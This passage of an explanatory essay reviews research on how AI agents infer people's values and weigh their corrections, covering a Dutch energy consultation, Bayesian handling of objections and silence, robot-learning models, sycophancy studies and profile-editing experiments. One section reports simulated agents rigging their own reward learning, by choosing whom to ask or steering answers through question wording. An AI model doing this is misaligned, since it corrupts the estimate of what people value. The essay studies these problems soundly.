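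Our resident's case shows why this may not work well. When the agent labels their one reason "cooperation", the reasons-only ranking puts cooperation first and ties everything else. Its distance from the points-only ranking is 8, but only 2 of that comes from a real conflict, over whether cost or cooperation ranks higher. The other 6 comes from the six pairs of values that the resident never wrote about. Once the resident corrects the label to "leadership", the distance rises to 12. The agent's mistake had made the resident look more consistent than they were, so the agent was less likely to ask them about it.

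The simulations had the first of these problems. Each round added about 5% of the residents to the training data, and the strategy kept choosing people who had written fewer reasons than average. Their reasons-only rankings had many ties, so these rankings were far from their points-only rankings whether or not the agent had misread anything. Large distances weren't unusual either, since the average distance across the survey was 8.0.

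Choosing residents this way did no better than choosing them at random or using uncertainty sampling, a standard technique that selects the reasons the classifier labels with the least confidence. With all three methods, the classifier came close to its best performance after training on about 30% of the reasons. Uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse value rankings after training on around 15% of the reasons, but the gap was too small to support a conclusion. The classifier was a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. A current model might need far less training to label the reasons, but it would still need some way to decide whom to ask.

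### What the evaluators could judge

To test the estimates, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to read residents' points and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each resident. The evaluators knew the consultation but had not seen the agent's rankings. In 281 of their 1,047 judgments, they said they didn't have enough information. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both answered, the 45% mentioned earlier. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

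On those 122 comparisons, the full method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. The full method combines MC with a rule that uses reasons to break ties and another that compares a resident's reasons for different options. Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31 with the same number of comparisons. The corrected cell in the starting matrix may account for some of the difference.

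The ratio of 2.64 is less impressive than it looks because the choices-only ranking is easy to beat when it puts cost at the top for everyone. The researchers also drew the comparisons from pairs of values on which their methods disagreed, so the ratio doesn't describe how the methods would perform on all pairs.

A more basic problem is that the evaluators read the same reasons that the method favours. If a resident wrote about leadership, the evaluators had an obvious clue that leadership mattered, and the method gave priority to that clue too. Counting the values in the reasons, while ignoring the points, did almost as well as the full method. The result therefore supports the claim that the method interprets residents much as an informed reader would, but it can't establish that residents' reasons are a better guide to their values than their choices are, because the evaluators may have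 assumed this too.

That assumption could change what the municipality concludes. On average, leadership ranked first when the agent used only reasons and last when it used only choices, though in the last case it was not significantly below self-determination. Annotators had found leadership mainly in reasons for the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and the starting matrix linked it to only three options, which limited the points it could receive.

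### Asking residents themselves

When the simulated agent "asked" a resident about a label, it retrieved the label annotators had already given. This is a reasonable way to test whether more labels improve a classifier, but it doesn't capture how a resident might respond after reading the agent's interpretation, such as by agreeing out of politeness or having second thoughts. The simulation also treated every stored label as correct, so the agent didn't have to decide how far to trust a reply.

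Later work on the same consultation suggests that outsiders' labels are a poor substitute for residents' own. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label the values in 50 of the written reasons, using 54 labels based on Schwartz's theory that were later grouped into 20 categories. The labellers' agreement on values was barely above chance (kappa 0.0144). They agreed much better about the topic of each reason (kappa 0.514), so they could generally tell what residents were writing about. The original annotators had a shorter list, drawn from the reasons themselves, and had discussed it, which probably made their labels more consistent, but consistent labels may still not match what the residents meant.

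Dobrinoiu and colleagues also found that a language model could partly learn how a particular person interprets text. Giving the model ten examples of how an annotator had judged the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of a reason raised its average score for predicting that annotator's value labels from 0.22 to 0.35 out of 1. An agent might similarly learn how a resident uses words, but these annotators were interpreting other people's writing.

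Another approach is to look for ambiguous reasons instead of inconsistent residents. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict when four annotators would disagree about the values behind an argument. Their best model scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. They suggest that moderators could use these predictions to decide where to ask more questions. An agent that did this might ask what our resident meant by companies "taking charge" and "bringing us along", even if the resident's points and reason seemed consistent. The study used a general collection of arguments, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant.

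The 2022 and 2025 papers both list direct feedback from participants as future work, but the group does not appear to have published a test of it. In the closest later project, *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues held four workshops with 12 people who use language models for research. Participants kept diaries of model responses that didn't fit what they needed or cared about, then designed ways to act on them, including maps and sliders. Some wanted the option of not engaging with the model at all. The workshops suggest how people might want to give feedback, but the participants weren't correcting an estimate of their values.

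A test with residents would also have to deal with a tension in the group's own work. The 2025 paper argues that policymakers should care about values partly because values tend to be stable. But one of the propositions Liscio (2024) put forward for debate with his dissertation, *Context-specific value inference via hybrid intelligence*, is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If so, a resident who corrects a label a week later may be able to say what their words meant, but a new ranking could come from a new decision.

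Other researchers have begun to use the existing estimates. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, used the rankings and matrices of the 876 residents who gave reasons to group residents with similar values, so that the municipality could offer different policies to different groups. If an annotator misread a reason and MC cut a link because of it, the mistake is now part of the data for those groups, and the resident has never had a chance to correct it.

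## How much should the agent trust a correction?

Outside Liscio and colleagues' simulation, an agent can't assume that every reply is correct, because residents sometimes let a wrong label pass and sometimes object to a right one. A correction is therefore only evidence about the resident's values. The agent can use Bayes' rule to decide how strong that evidence is, as long as it knows how people respond to right and wrong estimates.

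### Objections and silence

Suppose that after several votes the agent sees a 70% chance that our resident puts cost first and a 30% chance that they put sustainability first. It displays "cost first", and the resident objects. With $S$ for sustainability first, $C$ for cost first and $O$ for the objection, Bayes' rule is

$$P(S\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(O\mid S)\,P(S)+P(O\mid C)\,P(C)}$$

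Suppose also that residents respond correctly nine times in ten, so they object to 90% of wrong readings and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that sustainability comes first is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. It stays below 90% because the agent still counts the votes as evidence for cost. If the agent had been 95% sure that cost came first, the same objection would have raised sustainability from 5% to only 32%. An agent that overwrites its estimate after every objection acts as if nobody ever objects by mistake.

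Silence is evidence too, but it is often much weaker than a correction. Suppose residents leave a wrong reading uncorrected half the time and a right one 95% of the time. If the resident says nothing, the agent's confidence in the cost reading should rise from 70% to only 82%. An agent that wrongly expects people to correct nine wrong readings in ten, and to accept nine right ones in ten, would raise its confidence to 95%.

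| Residents | Object to a wrong reading | Object to a right reading | Sustainability after an objection | Cost after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 79% | 95% |
| Easygoing | 50% | 5% | 81% | 82% |

An objection means about the same from either kind of resident, because easygoing residents object less often but also raise fewer false alarms. The agent can therefore interpret objections roughly correctly while badly misjudging what silence means.

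The agent can also count the same evidence twice. After the objection, it might display "sustainability first" and ask whether that is better. If the resident says yes and the agent gives this the same weight as a fresh answer, sustainability jumps from 79% to 97%, although the resident has only agreed with what they said a moment ago. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes people making the same mistake. If a chatbot generates examples from a person's own guess and the person takes them as independent evidence, they become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

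### Corrections as choices

The response rates in the table are assumptions, but researchers who study how robots learn from people have models that can generate such rates. In Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the person picks one response $c$ from a set of responses $\mathcal{C}$ that they could have given. If $r(c)$ is how much they value the outcome that a response leads to, they pick it with probability

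$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the best response. When $\beta$ is zero, they respond at random and the agent learns nothing. If an accurate profile is worth 1 to the resident and an inaccurate one is worth 0, the careful residents, who respond correctly 90% of the time, have a $\beta$ of about 2.2.

The options a person had matter as much as the one they chose. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who switches off a robot. That person could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that they preferred stopping it to letting it continue. By the same logic, someone who watches and leaves the robot running has also made a choice. But the agent often has to guess what the other options were, and may guess wrong. For example, a resident may click "wrong" only because there is no button for "partly right".

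People also weigh the effort of correcting. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy et al., 2021) models someone who pushes a robot arm to change how it carries a coffee mug. The person wants the robot to do the task well but also wants to avoid effort, which grows with the force of each push. Suppose our resident dislikes objecting exactly as much as they value an accurate profile. If the reading is wrong, the benefit of objecting and the effort cancel out, so they object half the time. If it is right, objecting would take effort and spoil the profile, so with $\beta$ at about 1.5 they object only 5% of the time. These are the easygoing residents in the table, who may know their values well and simply find objecting a chore.

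If designers removed the effort of objecting, for instance with a single-tap button, the same model predicts that these residents would object to 81% of wrong readings and 19% of right ones. The agent would then learn more from silence and less from an objection.

The robot in these experiments learns from a push by comparing its planned path before and after. If someone pushes the mug closer to the table, the robot gives more weight to staying low for the rest of the task, instead of springing back to its old path when they let go. Bajcsy and colleagues first published this approach in 2017. One drawback is that a downward push may also tilt the mug, and the robot may then learn to tilt it. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature most closely related to the push. An edit to a value ranking can have similar side effects. A resident who drags sustainability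 from fifth place to first also puts it above three values besides cost, and may not have thought about those three.

### When people teach

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may behave differently from someone who is just doing the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the interaction between person and robot as a game. The person knows what they value and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same payoff, so the person has a reason to teach.

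In one example, a person makes two office items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person were working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that didn't know their preference would infer from this that they like staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

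Even doing nothing can be part of teaching the agent. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits because picking an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to mislead the robot.

An agent can go wrong by assuming that participants are teaching it, as Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. If someone walks along a pavement next to some grass, a literal robot, which assumes that people do what suits them, learns little about whether walking on the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes it has a teacher infers that the grass is probably off limits, because a teacher would have crossed it to show that it was fine. If the person only happened to take the pavement, the second robot's conclusion is too strong.

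Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as bad as the opposite one. Let $U(H,R)$ be how well a person and a robot do together, with subscripts $L$ for literal and $T$ for teaching. Then

$$U(H_T,R_T)\ \ge\ U(H_T,R_L)\ \ge\ U(H_L,R_L)\ \ge\ U(H_L,R_T)$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because, by definition, teaching a literal robot works at least as well as behaving ordinarily with it. So a literal robot with a teacher does no worse than a robot that expects a teacher and doesn't have one.

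Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. The literal robot was better at working out which colours were dangerous, even from people who had been told to teach, though in that group the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described only 70% of this group better than the literal model did. Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help either. The study shows that one model can predict what people do better than another and still be worse for inferring what they want.

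These people were giving demonstrations, so the result applies to corrections only by analogy, though the analogy is close. An agent that expects careful teachers will treat everything the resident leaves unchanged as confirmed. The literal agent is probably the safer default. If the resident moves sustainability above cost, it updates that comparison and leaves the rest of the ranking where the votes put it.

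All of these models also assume that the participant wants the estimate to be accurate. A resident who wants to look public-spirited may correct the agent toward values they don't hold, and a higher $\beta$ would only make the agent trust those corrections more.

### When the right value is missing

Bayes' rule divides belief among the explanations the agent considers. If the true explanation isn't among them, the agent is misspecified, and further corrections can make it more confident in a false explanation or keep it switching among false ones without settling.

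Suppose our resident cares most about the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which Liscio and colleagues left off their short list. The resident objects when the agent displays "cost first", and objects again when it switches to "sustainability first". If the agent treats the two objections as independent and each as correct nine times in ten, they cancel out, and it returns to its original estimate of 70% for cost and 30% for sustainability.

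Now suppose the agent had reserved 10% for "something else", with 63% on cost and 27% on sustainability. Two objections would raise "something else" to 50%, with cost at 35% and sustainability at 15%. The agent still wouldn't know what the resident values, but it would have good reason to ask.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a version of this into a robot arm. Their robot estimates $\beta$ separately for each push instead of fixing it in advance. It works out the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares that with the actual push $u$:

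$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Suppose the robot's model includes only height above the table. A straight push downwards changes the height efficiently, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also lower it a little, but they use far more effort than lowering it that much would take, so $\hat\beta$ is low.

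From $\hat\beta$ and the resulting path, the robot estimates the probability $p$ that a feature it knows explains the push. It then updates its weights by

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,p\,(\Phi_{\text{after}}-\Phi_{\text{before}})$$

where $\Phi$ measures the features of the path, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\theta$ says how strongly the robot avoids each feature. If $p$ is close to 1, it learns from the push in the usual way. If $p$ is close to 0, it barely changes its weights.

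Bobu and colleagues tested this method with 12 people, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, the method brought the robot's behaviour closer to the target than the usual method did. When the model included the feature, the study found no significant difference between the two methods. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction it can't explain, but it doesn't add the missing feature to the model.

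It can also fail when a known feature resembles the missing one. In another experiment, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model didn't include distance from a person. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, which the model did include, and the robot inferred from those paths, with high confidence, that they were protecting the laptop. Similarly, a resident who cares about fair distribution might accept "cooperation" as close enough, and the agent would have no sign that a value was missing. More varied questions would help, because "cooperation" is unlikely to explain every answer. A resident talking with the agent can also name the missing value, which a person can't do by pushing a robot arm.

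### An agent that chooses its own questions

So far the agent has only tried to find out what the resident values. Many agents also act on what they learn. For instance, an agent might recommend policies and earn credit when the resident is satisfied. Such an agent does better if the resident's values turn out to be easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it.

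Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. It is easier to do well as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent learns the same goal on average, whatever it does.

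Their stronger condition is that the agent can't influence the process at all. Let $R$ be a possible goal, $h$ the history of what the agent has done and observed, and $\mu$ the facts about the world, including what each parent would say. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ links the facts to the goal, so that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions can then change what it knows about the facts, but not which goal the facts support. This holds for the child if both parents would give the same answer. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child is equally likely to hear "banking" from either parent. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the outcome depends on whom the child asks.

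In simulations on a small grid, agents with riggable goals behaved strangely. One took a detour to hear the mother say "banker" although it already knew she would, which cut its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. Another knew both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the goal the parents would have given it.

An agent that estimates values could rig its estimate in the same way. If our resident tends to answer "cost" when a question mentions bills and "sustainability" when it mentions grandchildren, the agent can influence the answer by choosing which of the two to mention.

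Misreading silence has a similar effect. Suppose an agent expects careful residents but faces the easygoing ones in the table, 30% of whom put sustainability first. If it displays "cost first" to all of them, its average estimate of the chance that a resident puts sustainability first ends up at 18%. If it displays "sustainability first", the average is 52%. If it assumed the right response rates, the average would be 30% either way. This bias would arise even if the agent had no stake in the outcome, and an agent that earned more from one profile would have a reason to exploit it.

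Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. Whatever the agent actually does, it should pursue the goal it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it can't learn from that message what the envelope would have contained.

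For value estimates, the agent's target could be the ranking that the resident would have given without seeing its estimate. A correction would then count only as evidence about that ranking, and the agent would gain nothing by steering the resident. Answers given before the resident sees the estimate are the most direct evidence of that ranking. But this target excludes anything the resident works out with the agent's help, so it suits current dispositions better than reflective values. It also assumes a stable fact about what the resident would have said, which may not exist if they construct their ranking on the spot.

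Armstrong and colleagues think that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for correcting an agent during questioning, though it matters most for agents that benefit from the result. Designers can reduce the danger by fixing the rules for choosing questions in advance and by not rewarding the agent for the resident's satisfaction.

### How language models respond to corrections

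A language model has no explicit response rates unless its designers supply them. How it weighs a correction depends mostly on its training, and the evidence shows that models sometimes trust corrections too much and sometimes too little.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that models learned too little from corrections. Each model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller, who then said which flight they actually preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model from 2024, chose correctly on new sets of flights 45% of the time after one round and 51% after five. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly improved from 58% to 81%. The travellers' replies were always accurate, so the models had no reason to discount them.

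Part of the trouble may be models' starting assumptions. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. For our resident, that would be like starting with a 95% probability on cost. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models updated their predictions about biased coins roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions. But coin flips are much simpler evidence than a person's choices.

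Training can help. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. After five rounds, these models were right 68% to 76% of the time, up from under 40%. Models trained to imitate an assistant that always gave the right answer were right only 53% to 62% of the time, plausibly because the Bayesian program's guesses also helped models learn to stay uncertain while they had little evidence.

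Newer studies still find models that hold on to old information. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70% to 90% of errors in longer conversations to mistakes in the model's own earlier replies. Models tend to repeat these mistakes even after the user has corrected them. In *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep up with users' changing preferences, the best of 25 models answered 52.8% of questions correctly. When they were wrong, all 25 models showed a small bias toward the user's outdated preference, choosing it 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random errors.

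Models can also defer too much to the user, which is called sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came either from the user or from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were only 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the well-supported claims, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes.

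Instructions to resist the user had the same side effect of making models less responsive to credible sources. Shapira and colleagues also removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in two smaller models, targeting ones that supported sycophancy, and this too weakened the models' response to reliable corrections. So a designer who makes an agent less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting a resident's valid objection.

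The right amount of deference is different for values, though, because a user's bare assertion is weak evidence about an exam question but fairly strong evidence of what they care about. A model that has learned to distrust users on facts might wrongly distrust them about themselves. It is unclear whether it would, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive validation of people's moral views. None of these experiments had people correct an estimate of their own values.

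Designers could instead track the probabilities outside the model's replies. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several written hypotheses about what a user wants, each with a weight. When the user picks a response, a language model scores how well each hypothesis predicted the choice, and the agent adjusts the weights. A similar agent could handle objections and silence, and keep one hypothesis for "something else". It would still need realistic response rates, which designers could measure by showing participants some profiles known to be wrong.

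## Do corrected estimates predict people's choices better?

People can correct an agent sincerely and still make its predictions worse. To find out whether corrections help, researchers have to predict the same people's choices with and without them. Wojtowicz and colleagues have come closest to making this comparison directly. Edits improved their agent's predictions on moral dilemmas by a few percentage points, but improved its predictions of film choices less reliably. In other studies, mostly of recommender systems, edits have sometimes made the results worse or had no effect.

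### Giving the weights names

The choice model multiplies a person's weights by the differences between two options. The agent described each film or dilemma with 4,096 numbers, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore had a language model write five reasons why someone might choose each option in 100 pairs. It then merged the reasons into about 50 themes and condensed those into ten dimensions. For dilemmas, these include privacy, tradition, social harmony and financial prudence, which are fairly close to values. For films, they include humour, suspense and emotional depth.

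The language model then compared options on each dimension, for instance by judging which of two actions better protected someone's privacy. The researchers used these judgments to work out which combination of the 4,096 numbers best tracks privacy. The agent can then fit ten weights that a person can read.

The named dimensions improved predictions even without corrections. Among participants who only made choices, the agent predicted held-out choices more accurately with these dimensions than with ten random combinations of the numbers, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 points on films. This improvement was larger than any from edits. The named dimensions also did at least as well as ten unnamed ones chosen by a standard statistical method to capture as much variation as possible, so making the agent readable did not reduce its accuracy.

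However, the ten dimensions capture only about 15% of the variation among options in either domain. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anybody, but a participant who cares about some part of it has no statement about that part to correct.

### From an edit to a weight

After five practice questions, each participant made 20 choices. For dilemmas, they picked the action that seemed more ethical or understandable, and for films, they picked the film they would rather watch. In the two groups that could make edits, the agent then found the three dimensions on which the options differed most and showed a statement about each, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity".

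Each statement came from the latest choice alone, not from the agent's running estimate. Someone who passed over an action film because they disliked its star would read that they didn't like action films, and might have to object again the next time they skipped one for that reason. They would see the agent's overall profile only at the end.

Every statement has a numerical value, positive or negative, that depends on its level. If the participant affirms the statement, the agent keeps this value. If they remove it, the agent records a zero. Participants with the five-level scale could replace the value with any of the others. For each dimension $k$, the agent averages the recorded values $f_{t,k}$ over the $T_k$ choices after which it displayed that dimension:

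$$\bar\theta_k=\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_t f_{t,k}$$

Suppose an agent like this displays "You value sustainability" after four of our resident's votes, each time with a value of 1. If the resident affirms it once and removes it three times, the average is 0.25. With the five-level scale, they could instead move it to −1 those three times, making the average −0.5. Removing the statement only lets the resident say that sustainability didn't matter, not that they lean the other way.

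The agent rescales these averages so that their overall size matches the weights it would infer from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t\mid\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the weights make the person's actual choices likely. The second discourages large weights, so that the agent doesn't infer too much from a few choices. The third pulls the weights towards the edits, and $\mu$ sets how strongly. In Bayesian terms, the edits act as a prior, a starting belief that the choices then update. The choice behind a removed statement still counts in the first term.

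Edits should matter most early on, as a simple case shows. When there is one dimension, the options differ by one unit, the choices are nearly even, and $\mu$ is 1, the edits have about as much influence as four choices. That is about two thirds of the total influence after two choices and one sixth after twenty. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the advantage from edits faded as choices accumulated.

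### What the edits added

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of a person's 20 choices and predicted the remaining one, then repeated this for every choice. They compared the result with that of the same model with $\mu$ set to zero, so that it ignores the edits.

The size of the gain depends on $\mu$ and $\lambda$. The researchers fixed both values before the experiment so that the agent could show participants a profile at the end. They later tuned both values on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until they had used each fifth as the test group.

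| Domain and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

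Gains are in percentage points, and each row covers about 150 people. With 20 choices per person, a gain of 4.5 points means roughly one more correct prediction per person, and 2.3 points means about half of one. The live results are what an agent would have achieved if its designers had no earlier participants to tune it on. Only one of the four groups showed a clear improvement in the live results.

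Editing also took effort, since each participant judged 60 statements on top of making 20 choices. The agent without edits was still improving as choices accumulated, so it might have gained as much if people had spent that time making more choices, but the study did not test this.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated people who knew their own weights but made an error one time in ten when reporting them. At the live settings, these simulated people's edits improved predictions on dilemmas by 3.7 points when they affirmed or removed statements, and by 5.7 points when they chose levels. Real participants' edits improved predictions by 1.8 and 1.1 points. There were only 50 simulated people in each group, so these figures are rough. The five-level scale lets people tell the agent more, but only the simulated people benefited from that. The researchers suggest that real people may consistently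 overstate some dimensions and understate others. If so, a finer scale would also let them introduce more error.

### How much of the gain came from the participants?

The agent pre-selected a level for every statement, so a participant who clicked through without reading still produced a full set of "edits". People may also accept a pre-selected answer just because it is there. Such edits give the agent no new information, because it worked out each level from the choice the person had just made.

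The pre-selected levels could still have improved the predictions. An average over many choices is cruder than a set of fitted weights but steadier, so pulling the weights towards it can keep a few odd choices from shifting them too much. To rule this out, researchers would need to build one prior from the levels exactly as the agent displayed them and check whether a prior built from the participants' edited levels predicts choices better. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report this comparison or how often participants changed a level. They have released their data, so anyone could make the comparison without recruiting new participants.

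The tuned settings are another reason for caution. When the researchers held $\lambda$ at 0.01 and tried many values of $\mu$, the best gain from affirming or removing statements about dilemmas was 2.5 points, even though they picked it after seeing all the results. The gain of 4.5 points came mostly with $\lambda$ at 0.001. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the agent without edits overreact more to a handful of choices, so part of the larger gain may come from comparison with a weaker baseline.

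It is also unclear whether the researchers dropped a person's edits to the left-out choice before predicting it. If they didn't, the prior contained a hint about the answer, because the statements reflected which option the person had picked. The hint could be fairly large, since each dimension appeared after about six choices on average, and one choice could therefore supply a sixth of the prior on the dimensions where its options differed most. But such a hint should have improved predictions about films too, and affirming or removing statements about films didn't help at all, which suggests that any hint had little effect.

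Even a clear gain in prediction would not show what the agent had learned to predict. All 20 choices came from one session, and in the editing groups only the first choice was blind, so an edit could help predict later choices by influencing them.

The experiment could have tested whether seeing the statements made people more consistent, because a randomly assigned third of participants made the same kind of choices without seeing any. If the statements had this effect, the agent should predict the other two groups better than this one, even when it ignores their edits. However, all the pre-registered tests compare two models of the same person, and the appendices don't compare the groups' choices either. The study therefore shows that edits can help an agent predict people who are making edits, but not that the agent would predict the same people better a week later, or better than if it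 had never shown them a statement.

### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

At the end of the session, participants saw two profiles side by side, one with their edits and one without, and rated which was more accurate on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the edited profile. All four groups preferred the edited profile (last column of the table). The preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, although edits improved predictions less for films at the live settings, which produced the profiles people saw.

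People's approval of a profile they have edited is weak evidence that it is accurate, because they are partly agreeing with themselves. The live settings gave the edits more weight than was best for accuracy, especially on films, which kept the profiles closer to what people had said and probably made this problem worse. A designer who adjusted $\mu$ to please participants might well set it higher than one who adjusted it to predict their choices.

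Participants also rated one prediction from each model, usually for a pair of options on which the models disagreed. They rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate in every group, by 0.43 to 0.81 points on a six-point scale. This looks like a better test than comparing profiles, since nobody had edited the predictions themselves. But participants saw the predicted option highlighted before they rated the prediction, and they never made the choice themselves. Someone who had just told the agent that they love suspense might find it convincing that they would pick a thriller over a comedy, but still watch the comedy on a free evening.

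### Correcting an agent's idea of respect

Statements about single choices are a narrow way to correct an agent. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested conversation instead, using a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respectful behaviour. They watched clips of a blue character gathering apples on a grid where each of four characters owned an orchard, and explained whether the blue one was being respectful.

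A language model then guessed the rule behind participants' explanations and suggested other things they might consider. For example, it might guess that respect meant staying in one's own orchard, and ask whether picking up rubbish mattered too. Participants said whether the guess was right and whether the suggestions were relevant. They could also reassess the first clips, and seven of the 21 did. Finally, the system asked them about clips it was unsure how to judge.

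Participants then labelled 50 new clips, and the researchers tested the system on 20 of them. It scored 68%, compared with 59% for a baseline without the reflective part of the conversation. The score gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose between two harmful outcomes. The system scored 65% and the baseline 53%, but with so few people the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

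The baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies, explains that no participant used the baseline separately. The researchers built it from the same conversations, keeping only what people had written before the system offered its guess. The 2025 account describes a baseline that also covered the clips the system was unsure about. On either description, the full system had more of the participant's words than the baseline did. It might have done just as well if people had explained a few more clips, with no guess to correct.

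Participants also labelled the test clips after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed or sharpened their idea of respect. A person who had never thought about rubbish might start marking the blue character down for ignoring it. Feldman and Lynch called this effect self-generated validity. The system would predict those labels well because it had the part of the conversation where it raised the subject, which the baseline lacked. So the 9-point gain may come both from better understanding the views people already held and from capturing views they formed during the conversation. Capturing the new views could be desirable for an agent that is trying to estimate reflective values, but it isn't evidence that the first estimate was wrong.

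Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's labels, without any conversation. On respect, these scored 59%, below the conversational system. On the self-driving car, the better type of network scored 79%, well above the system's 65%. The conversation about cars also took longer than labelling, at over 18 minutes on average. Participants labelled all 50 scenarios in about 12 minutes, so 30 labels would take around seven.

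The difference between the two studies probably comes from how the options were represented. The network received each car scenario as 26 ready-made features, such as the ages of the people at risk, and only had to learn their weights. It received the orchard clips as raw grids, which participants judged using 12 different features, including whether the character collected rubbish before apples. The network can't discover a rule like that from thirty labels, but a person can state it in one sentence. This fits the idea that corrections are most useful when the agent doesn't yet know which features matter. The 2025 study used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so a current model might learn considerably more from the same conversation.

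### When editing a profile backfires

Recommender systems have let people edit their profiles for much longer. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, a 2007 paper by Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, describes an experiment that remains a useful warning. They built a news service, YourNews, that listed keywords from the articles each person had read and recommended similar articles. In one version, readers could see the keywords and add or remove them, and the recommendations changed immediately. The other version hid the list.

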